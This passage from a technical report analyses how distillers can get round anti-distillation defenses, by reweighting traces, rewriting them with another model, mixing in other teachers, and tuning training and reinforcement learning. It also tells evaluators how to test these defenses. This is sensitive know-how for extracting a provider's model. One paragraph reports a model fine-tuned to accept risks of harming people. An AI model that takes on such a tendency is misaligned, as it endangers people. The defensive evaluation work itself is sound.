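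A hypothetical batch of three traces shows how the weights work. The model has two parameters, and the gradient of its validation loss is (−2, 1).

| Trace | Gradient of log-probability | Value | Weight at η = 0 | Weight at η = 0.5 | Weight at η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean solution | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Solution, then junk | (1, 2) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Junk only | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

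For the clean solution, the inner product is (−2 × 1) + (1 × 0) = −2, so its value is 2. At η = 0.5, the weights of the three traces are exp(1) = 2.72, exp(0) = 1 and exp(−1) = 0.37, each divided by their sum, 4.09. At η = 0, the student is passive and the average value is 0, so a small step on this batch wouldn't change the validation loss. At η = 0.5, the average value is 0.67 × 2 − 0.09 × 2, or about 1.15, so a small step on the same text would improve the student.

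A defense that gave all three traces a value of 0 would have the same effect on a passive student, but reweighting the traces would not help the student.

At η = 2, the student learns almost entirely from one trace. The effective number of traces in the batch, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls from 3 at η = 0 to about 2 at η = 0.5 and about 1 at η = 2. An evaluator should check this number, because a student that learns from only a small part of its data can do badly even when the values are accurate.

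The theorem moves weight among different responses to the same prompt, but in the experiments in *The Distillation Game* the attacker collected only one response per prompt, so applying the theorem literally would leave every weight unchanged. The experiments instead compare traces from different prompts within each training batch, as in the table above. The derivation still works if the student may also shift weight between prompts, a slightly larger freedom than the formal game allows.

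### What reweighting recovered

The GSM8K experiment used 5,238 prompts for training, 2,246 for validation and 1,319 for testing. The passive and reweighted students differed only in how they weighted the traces, and the reweighted student used η = 0.5. The results are averages over three seeds.

| Benchmark | Defense | Passive student (%) | Reweighted student (%) | Protection, passive (points) | Protection, reweighted (points) |
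|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 57.2 | 56.7 | n/a | n/a |
| GSM8K | ADS | 34.3 | 51.5 | 23 | 5 |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 39.3 | 49.5 | 18 | 7 |
| MATH | None | 15.2 | 15.3 | n/a | n/a |
| MATH | ADS | 9.0 | 13.5 | 6 | 2 |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 9.0 | 12.9 | 6 | 2 |

On GSM8K, reweighting removed more than three-quarters of the protection from ADS and more than half of that from Product-of-Experts sampling. Reweighting didn't help on undefended text, so the gain comes from undoing the defenses. ADS had looked 5 points stronger against the passive student. Against the student trained with reweighting, Product-of-Experts sampling was 2 points ahead, but the standard errors of the two scores are 1.5 and 1.2 points, so the experiment doesn't show which defense is better.

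The smaller loss from Product-of-Experts sampling fits the theory. Reweighting exploits differences in quality between traces, and ADS produces some traces that collapse into repetition and others that remain almost clean. Product-of-Experts sampling shortens and simplifies traces more evenly, so reweighting has less variation to exploit.

Reweighting also raised scores on MATH, but the evidence is much weaker. It added 4.5 points against ADS and 3.9 against Product-of-Experts sampling. The 3.9-point gain could easily be chance, because the passive student's score under Product-of-Experts sampling has a standard error of 2.9 points. The ADS gain is more convincing because it is nearly three times its standard error, though a standard error from three seeds is a rough estimate.

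The defended teachers' reasoning was also of little use to an attacker. The same student reached 11.25% when trained on questions and final answers alone. Adding either defended teacher's reasoning would have left a passive attacker below that score and a reweighting attacker about 2 points above it.

### Why similar treatments gave such different results

Deleting repetitions from the traces greatly improved the ADS students in one paper, but dropping traces that contained repetitions added less than 3 points in another. This isn't a controlled comparison, because although the experiments used the same teacher, proxy and student, their training settings differed and the deletion paper mostly used stronger versions of ADS. Still, the published traces suggest some reasons for the difference.

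In the trace about the dog, the solution comes before the junk, so deleting the junk preserves a useful training example that a filter would lose by dropping the whole trace. *The Distillation Game* prints a trace with no solution, in which one sentence about a spaceship's speed is followed by a single word repeated to the end. Deleting the repetition would leave a useless fragment, so dropping that trace is the right choice. Deletion works better than dropping if most of the damaged traces resemble the one about the dog.

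The rules also differ. A filter that looks for one token repeated more than eight times in a row can miss a loop in which line breaks separate the copies, or one in which a phrase of several tokens repeats. The deletion program looks for both kinds of loop.

The filter's simple rules did a poor job of finding good traces, which was probably a bigger problem than dropping too many of them. Reweighting also acts on whole traces without editing them, and it did far better. On the same newly generated ADS traces, the passive student scored 32.7%, the one trained on filtered data 35.3% and the one trained with reweighting 51.0%. For Product-of-Experts sampling, the scores were about 31%, 36.5% and 49.2%. The collected text must therefore have contained enough good traces for a student to reach about 50%.

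An evaluator could test this by applying every treatment to the same set of traces, including a filter that drops those with the lowest estimated value. Deleting repetitions first and then reweighting what remains would also be a sensible test. None of these papers reports that combination, although a real attacker could easily try it.

### Where reweighting stops working

The largest assumption is that the attacker has a validation set. In the GSM8K experiment, the attacker could measure the student's loss on 2,246 held-out problems, more than two-fifths the number of training prompts. An attacker with solutions to that many problems could also train on them directly, so the fair comparison is a passive student trained on both the released traces and the validation solutions. N, the score without teacher text, should also include training on those solutions.

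Reweighting didn't help in the undefended setting, which is some evidence that the validation set itself didn't give the student much useful information. The missing control is still needed, because a student that already has 5,238 good traces may have little to gain from extra information.

An attacker who wants a generally capable model must also choose what to validate on. Validating on solved math problems would favor traces that help with math, perhaps at the expense of everything else. A test on GSM8K avoids this difficulty because the attacker's goal, the validation set and the final score all involve the same kind of problem.

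Reweighting also works only if some of the traces are useful. It recovered almost nothing at the ADS setting that cut the teacher's accuracy to 21%, because the weights in a batch always add up to 1 and the student can't skip a bad batch. For example, if three traces have values of −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1, their weights at η = 0.5 are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so the student learns from harmful text almost exactly as a passive student would.

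No provider would deploy a teacher that is right only a fifth of the time, but a defense could keep answers correct and still make every trace about equally unhelpful, for example by removing the key steps. Reweighting would probably recover little from such text, so a small gap between the passive and reweighted students is weak evidence that a defense is robust until the evaluator has also tried treatments that add back what is missing.

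## Paraphrasing and rewriting the collected text

Filtering and reweighting leave the teacher's wording unchanged. The attacker can also have another model rewrite the text and train the student on the new version. This could help where filtering can't, for instance when every trace contains a sound solution but in a form that a small model learns poorly from. But the rewriter may add reasoning that the teacher never released, so a student's strong performance after training on rewritten text is weaker evidence that the defense failed than it seems.

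### What rewording can and cannot undo

Rewording changes vocabulary, tone and sentence order but not content, so it should defeat a defense that harms students only through style. A faithful paraphrase won't restore a missing step or correct a wrong calculation. To fix either, the rewriter has to find the flaw and do some of the math itself.

Most published defenses change both style and content, so rewording should undo them only in part:

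| Defense | What the rewriter receives | What rewording could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Stylistic corruption | A correct solution among detours, or in jargon | Nearly everything, if the rewriter may drop whole passages |
| PART | A complete argument without self-talk, conclusions first | Nearly everything, by restoring the order |
| ADS | Stray tokens and loops, sometimes broken reasoning | The stray tokens and loops |
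| DOGe | Reasoning that changes topic or repeats itself | The odd wording and repetition |
| Answer-then-Edit | A compressed solution in dense prose | The dense prose |
| TARS | A solution without its most influential sentences | Very little |
| Trace rewriting | Dense prose, or almost no reasoning | Depends on how much reasoning is left |

The boundary between rewording a solution and solving the problem isn't sharp. TARS deletes plans and doubts before it deletes calculations, so many of the calculations remain. A model could write a plausible plan around them even if it couldn't solve the problem on its own. Javaheri and colleagues go further and have a weak model expand summarized reasoning into full traces.

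*Answer-then-Edit* contains no test against a paraphraser or a rewriting model, but it does report how much harm each stage of its defense causes, which helps to predict what such a test would find. These are the students' scores in percent:

| Training text | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original traces | 66.25 | 74.19 | 15.67 | 44.30 |
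| Compressed steps | 44.25 | 48.30 | 9.70 | 26.69 |
| Compressed steps in dense prose | 24.48 | 29.03 | 9.23 | 18.24 |
| Merged steps in dense prose (full defense) | 19.02 | 11.24 | 8.65 | 12.54 |

If a rewriter perfectly undid the dense prose and the merging but couldn't restore what the compression had removed, the Llama student would score about 44% on GSM8K, recovering a little over half of the 47 points it had lost. On MATH it would recover only 1 of the 7 points lost, because the compression does nearly all the harm there. These estimates may be too high because the defense also leaves out intermediate calculations when it writes the dense prose, or too low because a well-written version of the compressed steps might teach better than the bare list.

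### Tests with paraphrasers and a normalizing model

Researchers have tried three rewriters of increasing strength. Parrot paraphrases one sentence at a time. DIPPER, which is built on the older language model T5, rewrites whole paragraphs by replacing words and reordering sentences. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is instruction-tuned, so the attacker can tell it what to keep and drop.

Ma and colleagues used Parrot to paraphrase their optimized GSM8K and MATH rewrites before training students on them. These students did even worse than those trained on the rewrites without paraphrasing. Ma and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing further destroys the structure of the reasoning, and they take the result as evidence that their defense is robust.

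Another of their experiments suggests that the problem was Parrot itself. They also developed a watermark, a hidden association that the provider plants in 10% of the traces so that it can later recognize a student trained on them. The watermarking instruction preserves the logical steps and the answer, so these traces are close to undefended text. Paraphrasing them with Parrot also lowered the accuracy of students trained on them, so Parrot was unlikely to repair bad math solutions.

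A stronger rewriter might not have done much better on the GSM8K rewrites, though, because the public training file, as described earlier, contains hardly any reasoning. Ma and colleagues also had the teacher write in a dense, technical register without a separate rewriting step, and students trained on those traces scored within 3% of the undefended baseline. This suggests that the harm comes from what the rewriting leaves out rather than from the difficult language, although the 7-billion-parameter teacher may have ignored much of the instruction. MATH would be a better place to try a strong rewriter. A language-model judge rated 150 rewritten MATH traces at 3.83 out of 5 for quality, against 4.01 for the originals, so those traces probably still contain an argument to restore.

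Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested their style-switching defense against DIPPER and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On GSM8K, students trained on DIPPER's paraphrases still performed worse than students trained on undefended text. This is unsurprising because the defense inserts digressions and false starts, and a tool that rewords every sentence keeps them in reworded form.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rewrite the traces, with a general instruction to keep all facts, calculations and answers, remove irrelevant passages and use a plain, consistent tone. The instruction did not mention the defense's four styles. They found that the rewritten traces were easy to distill on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and they acknowledge that a capable rewriter can substantially undermine their defense. The loss to recover was fairly small, since the mixture of styles had lowered most students' GSM8K scores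 by about 10%.

After rewriting, the digressions, false starts and jargon made better training material than the informal scratchpad. Ngo and Chattopadhyay attribute this to length, because the three long styles give the rewriter plenty of detail to keep, while the scratchpad is terse. The style that is most disruptive in raw text may therefore be among the easiest to repair, so a provider that tests only on raw text could choose a poor mixture of styles.

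These two papers appear to contain the only published tests of rewriting defended text. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* lists ADS, DOGe, PART and trace rewriting among the defenses that researchers had tested only on unprocessed text. Trace rewriting doesn't belong on that list, because it was tested with Parrot, but the other three don't seem to have had such a test. Hartman and colleagues tried repeated queries and filtering against TARS, but didn't try a rewriter.

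Watermarks provide some indirect evidence about which signals survive rewriting. The watermark that Ma and colleagues planted was still detectable in students after Parrot paraphrased the traces, and was even easier to detect than before. This makes sense if a sentence-level paraphraser preserves statements of fact, even irrelevant ones. A model told to remove irrelevant passages might well delete the planted statement, but Ma and colleagues didn't test one. *Asking Back* (2026) also reports that a watermark survives paraphrasing by DIPPER, but DIPPER paraphrased the prompts there, not the responses, so the result doesn't apply to an attacker who rewrites collected text.

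### When the rewriter does the solving

A rewriter that can solve the problems itself may produce good solutions whatever the defended text contains. The student then learns from the rewriter, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that the defended text conveyed the teacher's reasoning.

When Ma and colleagues tested trace rewriting as a provider's defense, they told the rewriter to make the text worse for training. It still corrected the teacher's mistakes, and stronger rewriters corrected more of them. When the 7-billion-parameter teacher rewrote its own GSM8K traces, accuracy went from 88.8% to 88.1%. A 20-billion-parameter rewriter raised it to 89.3%, and a 120-billion-parameter one to 91.6%. When the 120-billion-parameter model was both teacher and rewriter, accuracy barely changed, from 93.5% to 93.3%. On MMLU-Pro, the strongest rewriter improved the 7-billion-parameter teacher's accuracy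 by 34.7%, far more than rewording could explain.

The test with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is open to the same objection. The rewriter was slightly larger than the 12-billion-parameter teacher and larger than any of the students, and it could surely solve most GSM8K problems by itself. It was instructed not to recompute anything, but Ngo and Chattopadhyay describe no check that it complied. There is some evidence that it used the teacher's text, because the terse scratchpad yielded worse training data after rewriting. If the rewriter had solved every problem afresh, all four styles should have yielded equally good data.

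Rewriting can also improve a student's score even when the rewriter doesn't solve any problems itself. Ngo and Chattopadhyay cite Lippmann and Yang (2025), who found that students learned more from synthetic solutions in a uniform format than from a stronger model's original traces. Rewriting might therefore help an attacker even if the provider had no defense, so an evaluator shouldn't count that gain as evidence that rewriting weakened the defense.

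Three controls separate these effects:

1. Have the rewriter solve the same training problems without seeing the teacher's text, and train a student on its solutions.
2. Have it rewrite the undefended text under the same instruction, and train a student on that.
3. Compare the answers before and after rewriting, and count how many change from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

The following invented scores come from tests of three defenses, each with a different rewriter. The untrained student scores 30 in every case.

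| Student's training text | Strong rewriter | Modest rewriter | Paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Defended | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Defended, then rewritten | 58 | 58 | 31 |
| Rewriter's own solutions | 59 | 38 | n/a |
| Undefended, then rewritten | 72 | 61 | 34 |

Without the last two rows, the strong and modest rewriters look equally successful. Each recovers 23 of the 25 points that the defense removed, so an evaluator would call both defenses broken.

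That conclusion is correct for the modest rewriter. Its own solutions bring a student only to 38, so the defended text adds 20 points, compared with 23 for undefended text. The controls reverse the conclusion for the strong rewriter. The attacker could have reached 59 without collecting anything from the teacher, so the distillation gain is 58 − 59 = −1 with defended text, compared with 72 − 59 = 13 with undefended text. The defense therefore removed the entire gain.

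The paraphrasing test mostly measures how badly the paraphraser handles math. Rewriting undefended text lowers the student's score from 60 to 34, so the drop from 35 to 31 on defended text misleadingly makes the defense look robust. Parrot may have had the same problem, which could also explain part of DIPPER's failure.

The evaluator can measure how rewriting changes the answers without training a student, but should report both how many answers were corrected and how many were spoiled. Suppose 3,500 of 5,000 defended traces have the right answer before rewriting and 4,400 afterwards. The net improvement is 900, but the rewriter might have corrected 1,000 answers and spoiled 100. A large number of corrections is a clear sign that the rewriter did more than reword the traces.

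A rewriter that corrects few answers may still be supplying the useful reasoning, since it can discard bad reasoning and write its own path to an answer that was already right. To check for this, the evaluator could plant known mistakes in the intermediate steps of some traces and count how many survive rewriting. A stricter test would use only problems that the rewriter repeatedly fails to solve on its own. If rewriting still restores the student's performance in that test, the useful reasoning almost certainly came from the teacher.

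### If the attacker can repair the text, what is left to steal?

A provider might reply that an attacker who owns a model good enough to repair the text does not need the teacher. This is true if a student trained on the rewriter's own solutions does at least as well as one trained on the rewritten text, as with the strong rewriter above. But it supports the defense only if a student trained on rewritten undefended text would have done better than both, because otherwise there was no gain for the defense to remove.

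If rewriting counts as free local work, as it does in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, then so does using the same model to solve the training problems. The evaluator must therefore include those solutions when measuring N, the score the attacker could achieve without teacher text, for any student recipe that includes a rewriter.

The reply fails when repairing a solution is easier than finding one. A model can recognize a digression about the weather without being able to solve the problem around it. The attacker may also have a rewriter that is good at school math and want the teacher for something harder. On GSM8K, both models may be so good that this difference disappears, which is one reason to test on harder problems. Javaheri and colleagues left GSM8K out of their main comparison of reconstructed and original traces for a similar reason, since real distillers probably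 target problems on which the teacher is much better than the student.

The reply is plausible for the style-switching experiment, but untested. An attacker with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct might have done just as well by training on that model's own GSM8K solutions, in which case the successful rewriting would do the provider little harm. A provider with a much stronger teacher couldn't be as reassured by this reply. It also couldn't assume that a 14-billion-parameter model would clean up long, difficult traces without damaging them.

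A large laboratory could afford to rewrite the responses it collects, even millions of them. Ngo and Chattopadhyay generated 7,473 defended responses to GSM8K problems in about 2 hours and 7 minutes on a single GPU. Rewriting them with a model of similar size should take roughly as long, because the output is about the same length. At that rate, rewriting 16 million responses, the total that Anthropic attributed to three laboratories in February, would take around 4,500 GPU-hours. Long reasoning traces could multiply that figure by ten or more, which a large laboratory could still afford. A defense meant mainly to raise the attacker's costs would have to make rewriting much more expensive or make the rewritten text much less useful.

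## Mixing several teachers and other data

A laboratory that collects text from a defended teacher will usually have other training data, such as responses from an open model, human-written solutions or the output of a second commercial model. Javaheri and colleagues expect a distiller to use a closed model's text alongside its existing training data or in place of it. Published tests of defenses almost always assume that the student learns only from one teacher. The framework in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* also omits other sources, since its query budget, data budget and interface profile all describe access to a single teacher.

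### What the defended teacher adds

Let B be the other text the attacker has, T the text from the teacher, and S the score of a student after training. Then

marginal value of T = S(B + T) − S(B).

This is the distillation gain for an attacker who already has B. If B is empty, it reduces to the gain in the usual test. The following invented scores are for one defense and three attackers:

| Attacker's other text | Without the teacher | With undefended text | With defended text | Marginal value, undefended | Marginal value, defended | Protection |
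|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 60 | 25 | 30 | −5 | 35 |
| Some human-written solutions | 40 | 62 | 52 | 22 | 12 | 10 |
| A full set from an open teacher | 58 | 63 | 58 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If the attacker has no other text, training on the defended text makes the student worse, so the defense looks excellent in the usual test. But if the attacker also has human-written solutions, adding the defended text raises the student's score by 12 points. This could happen if the defense mainly teaches the student to ramble or loop. A few clean examples might teach the student to finish an answer, and it could then benefit from the sound reasoning in the defended text.

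Protection is smallest for the attacker with an open teacher, but only because the undefended text would have added little. Evaluators should therefore report the marginal value of both the defended and undefended text along with protection.

### Indirect evidence on dilution

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that mixes defended text with text from a different teacher or with human-written solutions, so the available evidence is indirect.

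Ngo and Chattopadhyay ran the closest test, simulating a detector that misses some of a distiller's requests and so fails to trigger their style-switching defense. They applied the defense to 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training responses and left the rest in the same teacher's normal style. With up to half of the responses defended, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-8B scored about as well as with none. Scores dropped markedly only at 75% and above, and the drop was larger for Phi-4-mini, the smaller student. This defense would therefore achieve little with a detector that catches half of a distiller's requests.

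The defended half's contribution is less clear. The clean half may have been enough, or the student may have learned almost as much from the defended half as it would have from clean text. Training a student on the clean half alone would have settled this, but the paper doesn't report such a run. Some of the effect may also have been too small to detect. The full defense lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 6–7%, so a proportional loss with half the data defended would be about 3%, which is roughly the sampling error on a few hundred MATH-500 questions.

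In DistillGuard, Jiang replaced the teacher's responses to a random 5%, 15% or 30% of prompts with ones the same teacher had written under instructions to reach a wrong answer. He kept the total at 10,000 examples.

| Share of wrong answers | Student, MATH-500 (%) | Student, HumanEval+ (%) | Student, MT-Bench | Teacher, MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 |
| 5% | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 75.4 |
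| 15% | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60.0 |

The student's math and code scores barely changed, while its conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63, below the untrained student's 8.04. Jiang describes this decline as linear and extrapolates that even 100% wrong answers would lower the score by only about one point. But nearly two-thirds of the decline came with the first 5% of wrong answers. One training run per setting is too few to establish either a linear decline or a sudden drop.

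The code experiment barely tests the effect of wrong answers. When Jiang applied the 30% treatment to the teacher's own HumanEval+ responses, the teacher solved only about 2 fewer of the 164 problems, although roughly 49 answers should have been wrong. He suggests that much of the deliberately wrong code still works. If that was also true of the training data, the student was trained on few wrong programs.

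The math answers were wrong, since the teacher's score fell by 18 points at the 30% setting. The student's steady score suggests that it can keep the math it already knows when a minority of its examples are wrong. The score is weak evidence about whether a student could learn something new from such a mixture, because this student gained no math ability from the undefended text either. The series also stops at 30%. Without a run at 100%, there is no way to tell whether the good answers diluted the harm or the wrong answers would have done little harm on their own.

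Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested mixtures more systematically, though without a defense. They fine-tuned a version of Qwen3-32B to be more willing to risk harming people to meet an operational goal. They then had this version and the ordinary model answer the same reasoning and knowledge questions, and kept only the questions that both had answered correctly at least once. They trained students on mixtures of the two sets of answers, varying the proportions in steps of 25%, and measured how often each student avoided harm in separate decision scenarios.

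Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 31% of scenarios when trained only on the harm-accepting teacher's answers. It did so in 39%, 47%, 49% and 46% of scenarios when the ordinary teacher supplied 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the answers. Once half of the answers were ordinary, it no longer differed significantly from a student trained only on ordinary answers, while Granite-4.1-8B reached that point at three-quarters. Accuracy on the held-out questions did not differ significantly between mixtures.

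Dilution worked in this experiment, but the amount of clean text needed depended on the student. The damage from a defense may respond differently, because it is a loss of ability, while this experiment diluted a tendency to accept risk. An evaluator still has good reason to test several proportions of clean text on more than one student.

### The other teacher can help or hurt

The value of a mixture also depends on the other source. *The Distillation Game*'s experiment with commercial models used three teachers, including the Gemini model discussed earlier. On GSM8K, the Llama-3.2-3B student reached 54.8% with GPT-5.4 mini, 53.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 51.8% with Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On MATH, it reached 16.3% with Claude, 14.8% with GPT and 12.1% with Gemini. Training on Claude's text therefore raised the MATH score about 5 points above training on questions and final answers alone.

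These commercial teachers released summaries of their reasoning, not full traces. The same student scored higher on GSM8K (57.2%) when trained on full traces from the much smaller open teacher in the main experiments of *The Distillation Game*. An attacker who already had those traces might gain very little on GSM8K by adding data from any of the three commercial models, defended or not, but nobody has trained a student on such a mixture to check.

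Javaheri and colleagues found much larger differences when they changed the teacher for a Qwen2.5-7B student. None of these teachers had a defense. Minerva is a version of the MATH test, and "RL" marks models trained with reinforcement learning.

| Teacher | GSM8K (%) | Minerva (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 82.3 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RL | 88.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
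| Qwen2.5-14B-RL | 89.0 | 75.9 | 75.4 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 87.4 | 71.5 | 69.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.5 | 41.5 | 38.2 | 54.4 |

Replacing Qwen2.5-14B-RL with Qwen3-14B lowered the student's score from 80.1% to 54.4%, nearly 16 points below its starting score. Judged only by the student's score, Qwen3-14B would seem to have a strong defense.

Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because Javaheri and colleagues limited the student's answers to 2,048 tokens. Qwen3-14B can write very long traces, and a student that imitates them could reach this limit on hard problems while still finishing easy ones. This would explain why the GSM8K score held up while the other two fell by more than 20 points. An attacker who allowed longer answers might find that the student had learned a good deal.

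A stronger teacher isn't always better either. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested many pairs of teachers and students and found that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often did worse than one with 32 billion. No simple rule based on size or model family predicted which pairs worked.

Researchers disagree about whether combining teachers creates a further problem. *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) argues that mismatched reasoning styles can disrupt learning, so mixing traces without filtering them is risky. *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that teachers for math, code and instruction following rarely disagreed strongly, and that conflict was unlikely to be the main reason the combined student fell short. But those teachers scored text the student had written itself, and a student that has to copy several unfamiliar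 styles may have more trouble.

### How to test a mixture

A test needs one set of prompts and three responses to each prompt: one from the defended teacher, one from the same teacher without its defense, and one from the other source. The evaluator then follows these steps.

1. Assign prompts at random so that the teacher supplies 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the responses and the other source supplies the rest. Each larger share should include all the prompts in the smaller one, as in Tang and Yen's mixtures.
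2. At each share above 0%, train one student with the teacher's defended responses and another with its undefended responses.
3. At 25%, 50% and 75%, also train a student on the other source's portion alone.

This takes 12 training runs for each student model, before any repeats. The undefended runs are essential because a teacher can harm a student without any defense, as happened with Qwen3-14B.

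Keeping the prompts and the total size fixed also helps the evaluator attribute a change in the score to the defense. Otherwise, the change could come from different problems or additional examples. When Javaheri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a different set of questions, its GSM8K score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, slightly below the untrained student's 35.6%.

Teachers that contribute equal numbers of examples can contribute very different amounts of text. Ngo and Chattopadhyay measured response lengths on 20 GSM8K problems and found an average of 247 tokens without a defense, 512 with ADS and 1,465 with DOGe. At those lengths, if half the examples came from DOGe and half from the undefended teacher, about 86% of the tokens would come from DOGe. Because the usual training loss weights every token equally, the evaluator should report each teacher's share of tokens as well as its share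 of examples.

The baseline for measuring the marginal value of the defended teacher's responses depends on whether the attacker can get more of the other text in the mixture. Human-written solutions may be scarce, and then the baseline is a student trained on that portion alone. An open teacher can answer every prompt, so the baseline should be a student trained on a full set of its responses. If the mixture beats a student trained on only the open teacher's portion but not one trained on the full set, an attacker with access to the open teacher has no reason to query the defended one.

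The last check is whether the defense's damage spreads to what the student learns from clean text. Random mixtures can't show this, because both sources cover the same kinds of problem. For example, Jiang placed wrong answers in the conversation, math, and code data, so the decline in conversation scores could have come from the bad conversational examples or from the others.

The evaluator can measure spread by training the student on algebra solutions from the clean source and geometry solutions from the teacher, then testing it on algebra. Suppose the student scores 70 after training on the algebra alone, 71 with undefended geometry added, and 62 with defended geometry added instead. The defense has then lowered the algebra score by 9 points, even though it was applied only to geometry. If undefended geometry had also lowered the score to 62, the defense would not be the cause. Repeating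 the test with the subjects swapped would show whether the result depends on the choice of subject. The evaluator should also count unfinished algebra answers, because a student that has learned to write long geometry solutions may run out of tokens on algebra even though its algebra is as good as before.

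## Changing the training method and adding reinforcement learning

Filtering, rewriting and mixing all change the text that the student learns from. The attacker also chooses how the student learns from that text, including how many weights to train during supervised fine-tuning, the size of each update and the number of passes over the data. A laboratory that wants a strong reasoning model will probably follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which can repair some of the damage a defense has done.

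### Settings within supervised fine-tuning

Tests of defenses have used very different settings, but each paper has generally trained all its students with a single set:

| Test | Weights trained | Learning rate | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savani and colleagues | LoRA, rank 128 | 0.0005 | 4 |
| *The Distillation Game* | LoRA, rank 128 | 0.0005 | 3 |
| Jiang | LoRA, rank 16 | 0.0002 | 3 |
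| Li and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | 2 |
| Javaheri and colleagues | Not stated | 0.00001 | 1 |

The learning rate sets the size of each update, and the highest rate in the table is 50 times the lowest. Some of that difference is reasonable, because LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) covers distillation without a defense, and its experimenters lowered the learning rate to 0.00002 when they switched from LoRA to full fine-tuning. They also found that the loss on held-out data stopped improving, or got worse, after two passes. An evaluator who changes the training method but keeps the old settings could easily train a student badly and mistake its poor performance for an effect of the defense.

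Jiang argues that identical settings are critical, because any difference between students then comes from the defense. This is a good way to find out whether a defense harms a student under those settings. But an attacker doesn't have to use settings that suit undefended text. The following scores are invented, for a student that scores 30 before training:

| Learning rate | Undefended text | Defended text | Protection |
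|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 56 | 51 | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 60 | 35 | 25 |

An evaluator who used only the highest rate would report that the defense removed 25 of the 30 points the student could have gained, but an attacker who tried all three rates would reach a score of 51. The comparison at 0.0005 gives both students the same settings, which are good for only one of them. Comparing the best score on each text gives a protection of 9. The lowest rate is also misleading, since the student hardly learns from either text and the defense looks useless. The evaluator should run the same search on both texts, trying the same list of rates and numbers of passes and using validation questions to choose among them.

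Defended text may need a lower learning rate and fewer passes. ADS and DOGe both tend to produce improbable tokens, which cause the largest updates. These tokens may dominate training if the learning rate is high and the student makes several passes over the text. Smaller updates might teach the student the general method with fewer of the defense's distortions, but they might also teach it very little, so the evaluator has to try both approaches.

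The maximum length of a training example also matters. *The Distillation Game* used 2,048 tokens and Jiang used 4,096. Training software typically cuts off whatever exceeds the limit, so a long trace loses its answer and the student doesn't learn from it how to finish. A limit of 1,024 tokens would cut off many of DOGe's long responses on GSM8K but hardly any undefended ones. A student trained on the DOGe responses would then do badly until the attacker raised the limit.

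No published test appears to compare learning rates, or LoRA with full fine-tuning, on defended text. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (October 2026) follows the original ADS protocol and uses one training procedure throughout. Some papers vary other parts of training. For example, Ding and colleagues changed the amount of data and found that PART still harmed students.

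Ma and colleagues tried KPOD, a training method that gives more weight to the steps of a trace that seem most informative. On their optimized rewrites, it produced a worse student than ordinary fine-tuning, which they present as evidence that the defense is robust. But weighting the important steps helps only if the text contains them, and their public GSM8K file has hardly any reasoning left.

Fang and colleagues developed a defense that alters the teacher's scores and tested it against several algorithms for learning from those scores. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by an average of 8.79% for models they had used as surrogate students when training the defense, and by 4.52% for other models. Both figures are averages, but an attacker would pick whichever algorithm worked best.

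Without a defense, the number of passes seems to matter little. Javaheri and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 47.4% on GSM8K after one pass and between 45.5% and 46.3% after two, three or five, with all differences within sampling error. The number of passes could matter more when training on damaged text, because every extra pass repeats the damage.

Their tables also show how large an unexplained difference between two training runs can be. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 61.1% across three math tests in the main comparison, but only 42.9% in a run that kept only the traces with correct answers. They report that this filter raises scores by about 1 point at best. The RL score for the same model also differs between the two tables, so something besides the filter probably changed. If the lower-scoring run had used defended text, the 18-point drop would have looked like evidence that the defense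 worked.

### Why an attacker would add reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues point out that earlier tests of defenses, including those by commercial laboratories, measured the student immediately after distillation. Developers of strong reasoning models rarely stop training after distillation. DeepSeek, for example, put its R1 model through three cycles of distillation followed by RL.

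The experiments used GRPO, a form of RL in which the student writes a group of attempts at each question and scores 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. In its standard form, GRPO then computes

advantage = (attempt's score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If 2 of 8 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the question.

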